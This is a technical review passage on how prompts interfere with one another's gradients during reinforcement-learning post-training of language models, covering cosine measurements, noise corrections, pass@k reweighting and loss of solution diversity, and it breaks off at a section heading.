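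Grouping prompts by subject reduces computation and noise, but it also hides conflicts within each group. *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) points out that samples from a single task can conflict just as tasks can. Conflicts between groups are also harder to interpret when the groups share few inputs. In experiments on molecules, *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) found that gradients became a worse guide to how tasks were related as the tasks shared fewer molecules. Chat and mathematics prompts share no inputs, so a negative cosine between their gradients may reflect differences in wording or format as well as in the skills they require, and PCGrad handles these differences in the same way.

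A rule based on cosines can also miss disagreements about individual weights, such as those between different wordings of the same prompt. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) resolves them by adapting a rule that discards small gradient entries, finds the majority sign for each weight, and averages only the entries with that sign. This rule and a variant that drops entries at random nearly halved the variation in results between wordings of the same example when training updated all the weights, with little loss of accuracy. The training was supervised and used wordings that share a correct answer, which is an easier case than reinforcement learning on prompts whose answers differ.

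## What measured gradients show

Any rule for resolving conflicts is useful only if gradients really do conflict during training, and several studies have now measured this. The basic procedure is much the same in each:

1. Save the weights at one point in training (a checkpoint) and hold them fixed.
2. Choose a set of prompts and sample several responses to each.
3. Compute one gradient per prompt from its scored responses, as in a GRPO update.
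4. Write each gradient as one long list of numbers and compute the cosine for every pair.

A hundred prompts form 4,950 pairs. Without a KL penalty, prompts whose responses all earn the same reward are excluded, because their gradients are zero and the cosine similarity with any other gradient is undefined. The excluded prompts include many that the model almost never solves, and interference may harm those most.

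Gradients for a whole model take a lot of memory to store, so researchers often measure them for only some of the weights. Ge and colleagues trained low-rank adapters (LoRA), small matrices added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, used only the last attention block. When they checked the first, middle and last of one model's 36 blocks, the tasks with the largest and smallest gradients were the same in each. The angles between gradients may depend more on depth. In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, the share of weights on which gradients from different wordings of a prompt conflicted fell by about 23 percentage points from the first block to the last. This result comes from supervised training, but it suggests that measuring only the last layer could understate conflict.

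### A count close to half

Guo and colleagues sampled different batches from a single checkpoint and computed the cosine between the gradients of every two prompts in the same batch. The cosine was negative for 262 of the 563 pairs (46.5%). They then made one GRPO update with each batch and measured the change in log-likelihood on a fixed validation set. The batches with the most conflict had a lower median gain than the others, and some of them lowered the log-likelihood.

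Of the 563 gradient pairs, 262 had a negative cosine, slightly fewer than noise alone would be expected to produce. If the measured gradients contained only independent random errors, each as likely to point one way as the opposite way, every pair would have an even chance of a negative cosine. The expected count would then be 281.5, with a standard deviation of about 12. The observed count is 1.6 standard deviations lower, a difference that could easily be chance.

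The count also does not rule out real conflict. If half the pairs had a true cosine of −0.3 and the other half +0.3, about half the measured cosines would again be negative.

The link with validation gains has a similar weakness, because sampling noise could make conflict and poor gains occur together even when no prompts truly conflict. If every prompt in a batch had the same true gradient, the sampled responses could still push several of the estimates the wrong way. The batch would then show more negative cosines, and its average would be a worse guide to the useful direction. Sampling new responses to the same prompts would help distinguish real conflict from noise, because only real conflict should reappear. The uncertainty estimate in Guo and colleagues' own weighting method doesn't do this, since it varies the last layer's weights while keeping the sampled responses fixed.

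### How noise shrinks a cosine

A measured gradient is the true gradient plus an error from sampling. When the errors for two prompts are independent, they average out of the inner product, but they always add to the lengths in the denominator of the cosine. If s₁ and s₂ are the shares of each estimate's expected squared length that come from the true gradient, then

measured cosine ≈ true cosine × √(s₁s₂)

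Suppose the signal is 5% of the squared length of each prompt's measured gradient. A true cosine of −0.5, a severe conflict, would then appear on average as −0.5 × 0.05 = −0.025. If individual measurements scatter around that value with a standard deviation of 0.045, the spread Ge and colleagues found across pairs before training, this pair would show a positive cosine 29% of the time.

The signal share depends on how many responses go into each gradient. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, give an approximation for the expected cosine between an estimate from B responses and the true gradient:

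c / √(1 + ν/B)

The noise scale ν is the variance of a single response's gradient divided by the squared length of the average gradient. The constant c is the cosine between the true gradient and the estimate's long-run average. When c is 1, the signal share is 1/(1 + ν/B), where B is the number of responses per prompt, so a share of 5% with 16 responses corresponds to a noise scale of 304. If ν stayed the same, raising the share to 50% would take 304 responses per prompt, and 90% would take about 2,700.

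Wei and colleagues compared GRPO with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm in which a second network, the critic, supplies the baseline. They measured noise scales in two simulated control tasks, balancing a pendulum and making a jointed figure run. As episodes lengthened from 5 to 200 actions, GRPO's noise scale rose from 13 to 533 for the pendulum and from 144 to 4,032 for the runner. At a noise scale of 4,032, a batch of 16 episodes would have a signal share of 0.4%. The formula predicted the measured cosines well, with a median error of 0.015 for the pendulum and 0.003 for the runner.

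The networks in these tasks had only a few thousand weights, so the figures don't apply to language models. The theory gives some reason to expect a lot of noise there too. With a single reward at the end, Wei and colleagues' upper bound on the noise scale grows in proportion to the number of actions, and in a language model every token is an action. But the noise itself may grow more slowly than the bound.

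Sampling more responses cannot correct a value of c below 1. In the running task, PPO usually had less noise than GRPO, but errors in its critic turned its average gradient further from the true one. Cosines measured with a critic-based algorithm may therefore be wrong even with unlimited sampling.

Random errors in the reward add a further limit. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the length of a prompt's true gradient, divided by the typical size of the sampling error, is at most

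√G × (standard deviation of reward across responses) / (standard deviation of the reward's random error)

for G responses. A prompt with a 1% success rate has a reward standard deviation of about 0.1. With 16 responses and a random error of 0.5, the ratio cannot exceed 0.8, which means that the signal is at most 39% of the squared length. A program that always gives the same answer the same score has no such error, so the bound then places no limit on the ratio. Noise from sampling the responses remains.

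### Measuring the same prompts twice

The most direct way to check for noise is to measure one prompt's gradient twice with the same weights, sampling new responses each time. Without noise, the cosine between the two gradients would be 1. If the true gradient made up only 5% of the measured gradient's squared norm, the cosine would average about 0.05. This control shows how small the cosine between different prompts' gradients can be even when the prompts interfere strongly.

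It also allows a correction. Split each prompt's responses into two halves, a and b, and compute a gradient from each half. The inner product of the two halves estimates the squared length of the true gradient, because their errors are independent. This gives

corrected cosine = (ĝ₁ · ĝ₂) / √[(ĝ₁ᵃ · ĝ₁ᵇ)(ĝ₂ᵃ · ĝ₂ᵇ)]

where ĝ₁ and ĝ₂ are the estimates from all the responses. In the 5% example, with each full estimate scaled to an expected squared length of 1, the numerator averages −0.025 and the two products under the root average 0.05 each. The ratio of these averages is −0.5, the true cosine. For a single pair, the correction is itself very noisy, and a product under the root can even come out negative, so it works best on averages over many repeats or many pairs.

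*GradAlign* (2026) measured cosines between the gradients of training problems and those of a set of competition problems on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, then repeated the measurements with new responses. The correlation between the two sets of cosines was 0.30 with 32 responses per problem, 0.49 with 128, and 0.79 with 512. If the errors in the two runs were independent, about 70% of the variation in the cosines at 32 responses was noise. GRPO runs commonly use between 8 and 64 responses per problem, so a cosine from one ordinary training batch is a poor guide to how any particular pair of prompts interacts.

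*Learning to Retrieve via Reinforcement Learning in Embedding Space* (2026) drew 64 gradients from the same weights and small batch. It subtracted the variance divided by 64 from the squared length of their mean to remove the expected contribution of noise. The study used this correction to compare two ways of estimating the gradient. In five of nine tests, the corrected squared difference between their means was zero or negative, so any difference was indistinguishable from noise. The same calculation would work for comparing the gradients of two prompts.

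Gradients from GRPO contain some signal. *BPPO* (2026) compared the gradients of single responses to grade-school mathematics problems, keeping only the largest entries. Two correct or two incorrect responses to the same problem had much more similar gradients than responses to different problems. A correct and an incorrect response to the same problem had a low, negative similarity.

### Angles over the course of training

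Ge and colleagues tracked the cosines between questions' gradients while training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems. They sampled 100 questions, which gave 4,950 pairs at each of three checkpoints.

| Training step | Mean cosine | Standard deviation | Positive | Between −0.1 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000 | 0.045 | 50.5% | 97.7% |
| 260 | 0.039 | 0.066 | 72.7% | 80.3% |
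| 500 | 0.056 | 0.130 | 66.4% | 52.4% |

At the start of training, the cosine similarity between gradients from different prompts was near zero and was positive about as often as negative, as it would be for random vectors. By step 260, it was weakly positive for most pairs. By step 500, the average was slightly higher, but similarity varied much more between pairs.

Noise cannot account for the positive averages, because independent errors over 4,950 pairs would give a mean within about 0.004 of zero. The prompts therefore shared some useful direction by step 260. Noise also makes this agreement look weaker than it is. If the signal share were 5%, a measured mean of 0.039 would correspond to a true average of nearly 0.8. The prompts may therefore have affected one another substantially despite the small cosines.

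The wider spread at step 500 is harder to interpret. Ge and colleagues take it to mean that some pairs had come to help each other while others interfered, which is plausible, but random noise confined to fewer directions would also widen the spread. Cosines between random vectors that vary equally in d directions have a standard deviation of about 1/√d, so 0.045 matches about 500 directions and 0.130 about 60. Late in training, when the model makes few mistakes, each gradient depends on a handful of responses, which could confine the noise to fewer directions. Wei and colleagues left late checkpoints out of their noise-scale averages because noise dominates once the true gradient becomes small.

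Ge and colleagues also prove that GRPO converges when prompts interact, assuming that no two prompts' gradients have a negative inner product. They report that this assumption held throughout training. But in their measurements, about half the pairs had negative inner products at step 0 and a third did at step 500, so the assumption failed unless all those negative values were noise.

They use the three checkpoints to divide training into phases. Gradients were nearly orthogonal up to iteration 100, agreed weakly and fairly uniformly up to 300, and showed a mixed pattern after that. The advantage of dividing by the standard deviation grew in the second phase and stopped growing in the third, and they attribute the change to interference. On the easier problems, the advantage may have stopped growing simply because accuracy had already reached 96–98%, which left little room for improvement.

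On MATH, a set of harder competition problems, the version with the division led by 3 to 5 percentage points in the middle of training, and its lead narrowed near the end. Ge and colleagues explain this the same way, but they tracked gradient cosines only on GSM8K. The accuracy curves don't show whether the angles on MATH went through the same phases.

*SDO* (2026) found mild agreement between gradients of the last trainable layer in another GRPO run. The mean pairwise coherence was 0.17 with randomly shuffled prompts and 0.29 with similar prompts in the same batch. This fits the idea that similar prompts share useful directions, although the paper calls its statistics suggestive rather than conclusive.

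### Large gradients and small gains

Cosine similarity ignores the length of gradients, which can differ greatly between groups of prompts. Wu and colleagues used GRPO to train instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B on two task mixtures, sampling equally from each task. One mixture combined programming, the number puzzle Countdown, MATH, and questions about financial reports. The other combined mathematics problems from DeepScaleR, MATH and simple arithmetic. To keep noise from inflating the measured lengths, they split each batch in half and took the inner product of the two halves' gradients.

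On the 7-billion-parameter model, the squared gradient length for programming was up to 15 times that for MATH, which means the gradient was up to about 3.9 times as long. In the mathematics mixture, the squared gradient length for arithmetic was up to 33 times that for the other sets, which means the gradient was up to about 5.7 times as long.

Such differences in gradient length make a mild conflict more harmful. When two gradients have equal weight, a small step along their average harms the task with the shorter gradient if the cosine between them is below −(shorter length / longer length). If one gradient is 5.7 times as long as the other, this threshold is about −0.18.

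Long gradients are more of a concern because they did not reliably mark the tasks with the most to gain. Wu and colleagues measured learning gain as the rise in average training reward around a given step. On the 7-billion-parameter model, programming had the longest gradients but some of the lowest gains, and arithmetic gained the least of the three mathematics sets in the second half of training. Within a single task, longer gradients tended to accompany larger gains. Neither rewards, advantages, prompt lengths nor response lengths explained the differences between tasks.

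One possible explanation is that tasks differ in curvature. Suppose a task's loss is ½kx², where x is the distance from the best weights and k is the curvature. The squared gradient is k²x², which is 2k times the remaining loss. So if two tasks have the same remaining loss but one has 33 times the curvature, its squared gradient is also 33 times as large. Wu and colleagues make the same argument using upper and lower bounds instead of a single k.

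The study also tested drawing more prompts from tasks with longer gradients, with at least a 10% chance of selection for every task. Average accuracy fell in five of six comparisons, from 69.7% to 66.0% in the worst case, and rose by about one point in the sixth. It should have risen if gradient length were a good guide to potential gains. This is evidence against favouring tasks with long gradients, but it does not show that making the lengths equal would help. Because the study did not measure the angles between gradients, it is also unclear whether the dominant tasks harmed the others or only received more of each update.

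### The same question in different words

*Prompt-Robust Language Models* reports a mean cosine of about 0.54, much larger than the averages from GRPO. The comparison needs care because its training is supervised, so the gradient for a fixed example has no noise from sampling responses, which would lower the cosine. *Rethinking Muon Beyond Pretraining* (2026) reports that gradients in reinforcement learning with checkable rewards have a much lower signal-to-noise ratio than supervised ones, and derives this under simplified assumptions. The 0.54 figure also compares gradients from different wordings of one example, which have far more in common than two unrelated problems.

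The share of weights with opposite gradient signs, 57% in Llama 3.2 1B and 64% in Llama 3.1 8B, depends on how they are counted. A weight is included if its gradient has opposite signs for at least two wordings, and each training set had between 4 and 12 wordings. If the signs were random, 87.5% of weights would be included with four wordings and about 94% with five. The observed shares are well below that, so they are consistent with the substantial agreement that the cosine indicates. Averaging the gradients cancelled only 18–20% of their length.

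*Prompt-Robust Language Models* cites these conflicts as the reason that batches mixing all wordings of an example give weaker results. On the 1B model, mixed batches gave a lower average score on new tasks than batches with one wording each (0.524 against 0.534). On the 8B model, which had more contested weights, mixed batches scored slightly higher (0.648 against 0.645).

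## Experiments on mathematics problems

Gradient cosines predict the effect of one small step, while training experiments measure the effect of many. However, these experiments often do not show whether other prompts caused a decline. Mathematics problems suit training experiments because a program can check the answers, and researchers can measure how hard each problem is for a model before training.

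### One hard problem and one easy problem

Qu and colleagues looked for ray interference, in which problems that a model often solves hold back progress on those it rarely solves. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct on a single hard problem, and then on the same problem together with one easy problem. The easy problem was closely related to the hard one in one run and unrelated in another, as measured by the cosine between their text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the content of a text. The untrained model solved the two easy problems at similar rates, so their difficulty cannot explain a difference between these two runs.

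When the model trained on the hard problem alone, it earned no reward until it happened to find a correct answer, and then it learned quickly. When it also trained on the unrelated easy problem, it soon mastered the easy problem but took much longer to learn the hard one. The related problem did less harm, and it is unclear whether it slowed learning at all. Qu and colleagues write in the text that it slightly sped up training, but they write in a figure caption that the model needed many more steps than with the hard problem alone.

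An easy problem can also slow learning on a hard one just by taking up part of each batch. To account for this, one of the paper's plots shows success on the hard problem against the number of responses generated for it, rather than against training steps. The comparison between the related and unrelated problems doesn't need this adjustment if both runs divided their responses in the same way.

Luck is harder to rule out. Suppose the model solves the hard problem once in a thousand attempts and generates eight responses to it per step. The first success would then take about 125 steps on average, with a standard deviation almost as large. Two runs with the same settings could easily differ by a hundred steps, so the result would be more convincing with many hard problems and several runs on each.

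### Hundreds of problems at once

The same study also trained the model on 256 hard problems, alone and mixed with easier ones. A problem counted as hard if the untrained model failed it in all 128 attempts of up to 32,000 tokens each. The untrained model solved the easier problems about 30% of the time. Some runs also gave the model the opening of a written solution as a hint. The table gives success rates in percent on the hard problems and on AIME 2025, a competition for school students.

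| Training problems | Hard, pass@1 | Hard, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.6 | 7.4 | 48.1 |
| Hard only | 13.6 | 32.9 | 49.6 |
| Hard and 256 easy | 8.2 | 23.8 | 57.2 |
| Hard and 1,000 easy | 2.2 | 25.1 | 61.9 |
| Hard, with hints | 15.5 | 42.5 | 53.1 |
| Hard, with hints, and 256 easy | 14.3 | 38.9 | 58.8 |
| Hard, with hints, and 1,000 easy | 14.0 | 36.4 | 62.0 |

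Adding 256 easy problems cut pass@1 on the hard problems from 13.6% to 8.2%, and adding 1,000 cut it to 2.2%. Adding problems that the untrained model solved about 60% of the time reduced the number of hard problems the model could solve at all by more than adding problems it solved 30% of the time.

Qu and colleagues do not report matching the number of responses per hard problem in these larger runs. If every run had the same number of steps and batch size, each hard problem would have received half as many responses with 256 easy problems added as with none, and about a fifth as many with 1,000. Some of the loss could therefore be due to less training on the hard problems.

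The pass@16 results also suggest too little practice on the hard problems. The model trained with 1,000 easy problems had about a quarter of the pass@1 of the model trained with 256, but its pass@16 was slightly higher. It could solve about as many of the hard problems within 16 attempts, but it solved each less reliably. This would happen if the model rarely revisited each problem, because it would have few chances to reinforce a solution it had found.

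The learning curves are better evidence for interference. Adding easy problems sped up early progress on the hard set, but pass@32 then levelled off, while it kept rising in the run on hard problems alone. Less practice on hard problems should slow progress without stopping it. Comparing the runs at equal numbers of responses per hard problem would show how much of the gap remains.

Training on the easy problems raised pass@1 on AIME 2025 from 49.6% to 57.2% and then to 61.9%, though it held back performance on another set of problems. AIME 2025 presumably benefited because its problems are closer in difficulty to the easy ones.

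### What hints changed

For each hard problem, Qu and colleagues looked for the shortest opening of the solution from which the untrained model could reach a correct answer at least once, and used it as a hint. If none worked, they used a random opening of less than a quarter of the solution. They then trained the model on equal numbers of hinted and unhinted versions, with an instruction to continue from the hint. They rewarded the model only for what it wrote after the hint, and never trained it to reproduce the hint.

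Hints nearly removed the damage that easy problems did to performance on hard ones. With 1,000 easy problems in the mixture, hints raised pass@1 on the unhinted hard problems from 2.2% to 14.0%, even though these problems made up only about 17% of the prompts, compared with 20% in the run without hints. A small share of the training therefore does not by itself prevent the model from improving on hard problems if it has another source of successes on them.

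The gain depends on positive interference, since the model has to transfer what it learns from the hinted prompts to the unhinted ones. Qu and colleagues tested this by telling the model not to repeat or paraphrase any part of the hint. Performance improved on the hinted prompts but fell on the unhinted ones. Their explanation is that a model that goes back over the hint's steps also learns to solve the problem from points it could reach unaided, and that the instruction prevented this.

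Hints address only one of the two conditions for ray interference, slow learning where success is rare. The fact that hints worked shows that a shortage of correct answers was a large part of the problem, but the study did not measure how strongly the gradients from easy and hard problems conflicted.

### Relearning one problem

In *ReSI-Math*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on one problem at a time, so any change in its performance on other problems had to come from updates for that single problem. Their main model was Qwen3-VL-8B, which accepts text and images. In each of three stages, they chose a problem that the model solved some of the time, trained on it for up to 700 steps with 16 responses per step and no KL penalty, and kept the checkpoint that scored best on a development set. The second and third stages used two versions of a problem about the volume of a prism,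 and the first used an unrelated problem.

After the third stage, the model solved the first problem in 11 of 16 attempts and four versions of the prism problem in all 64 attempts. Cui and colleagues then trained it on the first problem again.

| Step | First problem | Four prism problems |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11/16 | 64/64 |
| 25 | 10/16 | 22/64 |
| 50 | 11/16 | 19/64 |
| 100 | 12/16 | 17/64 |
| 125 | 16/16 | 24/64 |
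| 200 | 16/16 | 23/64 |

By step 200, the score on the first problem had risen to 16 out of 16, and the score on the four prism problems had fallen from 64 to 23 out of 64. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, fell from 86.8% to 84.8%. The drop on the prism problems is far too large to be sampling error, although the four problems are so similar that they amount to little more than one observation.

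The timing makes it unlikely that one kind of problem simply improved at the expense of the other. Almost all the damage to the prism problems occurred in the first 25 steps, before the first problem had improved at all. When the first problem improved, between steps 100 and 125, the prism problems did slightly better than before. The second stage began similarly. Within 50 steps, the first problem fell from 16 to 10 correct answers out of 16, while the problem in training rose only from 5 to 6. One possible cause is the start of a new stage itself. If the optimizer's running averages were reset at the start of each stage, its first steps could have been large even where the gradients were small.

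The gain on the first problem was also modest. The model had already scored 14 out of 16 on it at two checkpoints during the third stage, while training on a prism problem.

Results from a smaller, 4-billion-parameter model in the same study are a further reason for caution. In the first stage, its score on the problem it was training on fell from 5 out of 16 to zero. In the second stage, its score on the new target problem fell from 10 to zero within 200 steps. No other prompts were present to interfere, so the training procedure was unstable. The same instability could have damaged the larger model's performance on the prism problems. Starting from the same checkpoint and training on some other problem, or on a prism problem again, would show whether relearning the first problem caused the damage.

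### One problem that helps many

Training on a single problem often has the opposite effect. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) reported in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* that training on one problem can substantially improve mathematical reasoning. Cui and colleagues started from this result, and their own data include several such cases.

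In the clearest example, training a 2-billion-parameter model on one problem raised its score on a problem from a different family as much as training on that second problem directly. While the model trained on the first problem, its score on the second rose from 1 to 13 out of 16 over 700 steps. The researchers later trained directly on the second problem, starting from an earlier checkpoint that scored 2 out of 16 on it, and the model again took 700 steps to reach 13.

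After training on only three of its 28 candidate problems, the larger model went from 37 correct answers in 448 attempts on the whole pool to 128. The three training problems made up 48 of the attempts, so correct answers on the other 25 rose from at most 37 in 400 attempts to at least 80, although some of those 25 may have been close variants of the three.

Such broad gains probably come from habits that help on nearly every problem, such as checking a step or finishing with an answer in the required form. The gain also depends on which problem is used. Training on one randomly picked problem raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average over four benchmarks by only 0.08 points, compared with 0.93 for the problem that Cui and colleagues selected for its mix of right and wrong answers. The same kind of training can therefore produce strong positive interference or a sudden loss, and these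 experiments don't show how to predict which will occur.

### Why training for pass@k can lower pass@1

A change of objective can also bring out interference by altering how much each prompt counts. If a model solves a prompt with probability p in one attempt, the chance that all k independent attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Its derivative with respect to p is the weight

w_k(p) = k(1 − p)^(k−1)

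By the chain rule, the pass@k gradient for a prompt with success rate p is w_k(p)∇p, the pass@1 gradient multiplied by a nonnegative weight, so the two gradients never conflict on a single prompt. But the weight is much larger for prompts that the model rarely solves. At k = 8, it is about 3.8 for a prompt with a 10% success rate and 0.06 for one with a 50% success rate, a ratio of 61.

Barakat and colleagues show how this reweighting can turn agreement on every prompt into conflict on average. Write J_1 and J_k for pass@1 and pass@k averaged over all prompts, and a(x) for the agreement score, the inner product of one prompt's success gradient with the average. Then

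∇J_k · ∇J_1 = E[w_k(x) a(x)] = E[w_k(x)] ‖∇J_1‖² + cov(w_k(x), a(x))

The first term on the right is never negative, so the two gradients can conflict only if the covariance is negative enough to outweigh it. This means that the prompts with the largest weights tend to disagree with the average. If no prompt has a negative agreement score, the gradients cannot conflict for any value of k.

The reversal appears in their two-prompt toy model, where the prompts have success rates of 0.86 and 0.10 and agreement scores of about 0.0019 and −0.0013. At k = 10 the weights are about 0.0000002 and 3.9, so the update follows the harder prompt's gradient almost exactly, and its cosine with the pass@1 gradient is −0.77. One step of size 5 raises pass@10 from 0.83 to 0.95 and lowers pass@1 from 0.48 to 0.46. The weighted average of the agreement scores is already negative at k = 2, where the weights are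 0.28 and 1.8.

This happens in practice only if hard prompts have negative agreement scores. Barakat and colleagues measured the scores for two reasoning models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, using 2,000 competition problems and 32 responses to each. For the larger model, they kept 86 hard problems, with success rates below 10%, and 464 easy ones, with rates above 85%. Most of the hard problems had negative scores, and most of the easy ones had positive scores. The mean score was 0.0028 with equal weights and −0.0011 after multiplying each score by the problem's pass@k weight.

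The filter makes this result weak evidence about ordinary training. It removed almost three quarters of the problems, including all those with middling success rates, where gradients tend to be largest. The remaining set had more than five easy problems for every hard one, so the average gradient mainly reflected the easy ones. Other cut-offs gave the same sign, but they all excluded problems with middling success rates. The experiment also measured gradients only for the model's final hidden layer.

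The estimates for the hard problems were noisy as well. At k = 32, the formula gives weights of about 12, 4 and 1.5 for problems with one, two and three correct responses out of 32, close to the three values in the study's plots. This suggests that the 38 problems with the largest weight had one correct response each and together supplied more than three quarters of the total weight.

Such estimates can be misleading. In one similar test on programming problems, the pair with the most negative inner product consisted of two problems that the model solved in every recorded attempt. The true success gradient is zero for a problem that a model always solves. The estimates were not zero because the method averages the log-probability gradients of correct responses without subtracting a baseline, which leaves sampling noise.

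### A full training run for pass@8

Barakat and colleagues also ran an experiment without the filter. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct to maximize pass@8 for 500 steps, training only low-rank adapters. They repeated the run five times, each with a different random sample of 2,000 training problems, and tested every model on the same 500 held-out problems, sampling 32 responses to each. They computed the gradients over all the trainable weights.

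| Step | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Cosine between the pass@1 and pass@8 gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.1% | 83.8% | +0.032 |
| 125 | 69.8% | 84.5% | −0.066 |
| 250 | 69.2% | 85.0% | −0.154 |
| 375 | 68.5% | 85.0% | −0.133 |
| 500 | 67.7% | 85.5% | −0.246 |

Pass@8 rose by 1.65 percentage points and pass@1 fell by 2.40, each with a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.5 points. The cosine became negative early and stayed negative. Pass@1 fell faster in each successive quarter of the run.

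Noise is unlikely to have made the inner product negative. Both gradients came from the same responses, so each prompt's sampling error entered both with a weight of the same sign. These shared errors raise the inner product on average.

Conflict between prompts may not have caused the whole decline in pass@1. Part of the decline could have happened with any further training of this model. The pass@8 objective also gives almost no weight to problems that the model usually solves. At a success rate of 90%, the weight is less than a millionth. The objective therefore does little to preserve performance on those problems, and noisy training steps could reduce it even if no gradients conflicted. Barakat and colleagues did not report a run trained for pass@1 with the same data, steps and learning rate, which would help separate these causes.

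On much harder problems, training for pass@k may not improve pass@k. When Qu and colleagues tried it on their hard set, larger values of k led to fewer solvable problems and lower rewards. The weight formula suggests one reason. If p is close to zero on every problem, every weight is close to k, so the objective shifts little effort from one problem to another. It also still provides no gradient on problems where all the attempts fail.

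### Losing the base model's solutions

Nguyen and colleagues studied ordinary GRPO runs on a large training set, which are closer to normal practice but harder to interpret. They trained three models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, on DeepScaleR, a collection of about 40,000 mathematics problems. Before training, they had each base model write four responses to each problem. During training, they tracked how likely the current model was to produce those responses.

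The correct responses became steadily less likely during training, and later updates lowered their log-likelihood by more than earlier ones. Pass@1 rose on four benchmarks, but pass@256 fell below the base model's level after about 300 steps and kept falling until the run ended at step 500. In the final results, GRPO raised pass@1 for all three models on all four benchmarks, but success within 256 or more attempts fell in 10 of the 12 cases. For the 7-billion-parameter model on Minerva, a set of quantitative reasoning problems, pass@1 rose from 11.6% to 29.4% while pass@256 fell from 66.9% to 60.7%.

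With a KL penalty, such a fall would clearly depart from the tilted target, which gives every correct response a higher probability than the reference model does. These runs had no KL penalty, so the objective did not favour keeping many correct solutions over keeping one.

Most of the fall must have come from updates for other problems. Each step used a batch of 64 prompts, so 500 steps covered at most 32,000, and the average training problem appeared less than once. The benchmark problems did not appear in training. Prompts therefore affected one another, but this does not show that they competed.

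Nguyen and colleagues also compared pairs of checkpoints and found that larger falls in the likelihood of correct solutions went with larger falls in pass@128. This is weaker evidence for interference than it seems, because the two would be correlated whatever the cause. Both tend to fall during training, and a model that is less likely to write known correct solutions will usually solve fewer problems.

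### Clipping and KL penalties

To check GRPO's clipping, Nguyen and colleagues recorded how far probability ratios fell outside the allowed range of 0.8 to 1.2. The violations stayed stable on the training batch but grew throughout the run on the base model's stored responses. This supports their argument that clipping does little for prompts outside the batch, but the measurement was made with clipping in place, so it doesn't show how the violations would differ without it.

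Their argument that the usual KL penalty penalizes omitted responses too little also remains untested, because all their GRPO runs set its coefficient to zero. The only penalty they tried was the reverse form, KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), which penalizes such omissions heavily. It was part of a new method, SELF, which also trains only on problems where the model's single most likely response is wrong. SELF beat GRPO in all 12 cases when the model was allowed many attempts per problem, but it made both changes at once, so the comparison does not isolate the penalty's contribution.

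### Competition between prompts or narrowing within each one

Nguyen and colleagues attribute the loss of coverage to training that improves performance on easily solved problems at the expense of others. Another explanation is that on-policy training narrows the distribution of responses to each prompt, and would do so even if each prompt had its own model weights.

The effect appears even with a single prompt and three possible responses. Suppose the base model gives one correct solution with probability 30%, another correct solution with probability 10%, and a wrong answer with probability 60%. Each response has its own logit, and training follows the exact gradient of the success rate p. The logit of a correct response with probability π then rises at a rate of π(1 − p), so the logit of the more common solution rises faster.

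| Success rate | Common solution | Rarer solution |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% | 10% |
| 66% | 54% | 12% |
| 89% | 79% | 10% |
| 97% | 91% | 6% |
| 99% | 96% | 3% |

The rarer solution gains a little probability at first and then loses most of it, although it is correct and no other prompt is involved. Part of this loss would appear as a decline in the likelihood of the base model's correct solutions. Nguyen and colleagues' own illustration also has only one context. In their 50-action bandit, on-policy training concentrated on the more likely of two correct actions, while supervised training made the two equally likely.

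Narrowing can reduce pass@256 when it favours a wrong solution, but not when it favours a correct one. The reward in these GRPO runs makes narrowing towards a wrong solution more likely. A correct answer earned 1, a wrong answer in the required format −0.5, and a response without a properly formatted answer −1. If all eight responses to a hard problem are wrong and one of them lacks the format, the other seven receive positive advantages, and the update makes those wrong answers more likely.

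The sampling method can exaggerate the loss. The evaluations used a temperature of 0.6, which favours likely tokens, and at each step discarded the least likely tokens, up to about 5% of the total probability. A solution that has become rare may therefore never appear in 256 attempts, even if the model could still produce it with less restrictive sampling. Repeating the test at a higher temperature would be an easy first check.

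The average problem appeared less than once in these runs, so narrowing must have spread from prompt to prompt. It may have spread as a general tendency to commit to the most likely response, which would affect each prompt much as training on that prompt alone would. Such a tendency differs from a conflict in which improving on one prompt requires getting worse on another.

The results on Minerva are the best evidence for something more than general narrowing. The Qwen models initially reasoned sometimes in program code and sometimes in ordinary language. Code worked better on Minerva, but language worked better on the training problems, and during training the models switched almost entirely to language. Coverage on Minerva fell. However, a model trained only on Minerva might also have dropped code if it had initially used language more often on those problems.

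To determine whether interference between prompts contributes to the narrowing, researchers could train separate copies of the base model, each on one problem, until each copy matches the jointly trained model's success rate on its problem. They could then compare the copies with the joint model on pass@256 and on the likelihood of the base model's correct solutions. If the copies decline as much as the joint model on these measures, each prompt's own training is enough to explain the narrowing. If the joint model declines more, the other prompts account for the difference. For problems on which joint training lowered the success rate, the models would have to be compared at equal numbers of responses instead, because a separate copy's success rate may never fall that low. The control would need many problems and several runs of each, because single-problem training was unstable in Cui and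 colleagues' experiments.

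## Training runs that combine several domains

Developers usually want one model that can do mathematics, write code and hold a conversation. They can train it jointly, mixing the domains in each batch and maximizing a weighted average of their rewards, or in stages, maximizing the reward on one domain at a time. In staged training, the objective for a later stage doesn't penalize the model for losing what it learned earlier.

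In the model with one private weight per question and one shared weight, joint training at β = 0.5 from even odds raises success on both 97 and 91 to 88%. Training on 97 alone also brings success on 97 to 88%, by raising its private weight a and the shared weight c to 1 each, but it leaves the correct answer for 91 at a logit of −1. A second stage on 91 brings that logit to its target of 2 by raising the private weight b to 1.5 and lowering c to −0.5. Success on 97 then falls to 62%, although other weights would bring both questions to 88%. Returning to 97 brings its success back to 88% and lowers success on 91 only to 78%. Each further switch halves the remaining shortfall in the logit.

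### Two staged runs

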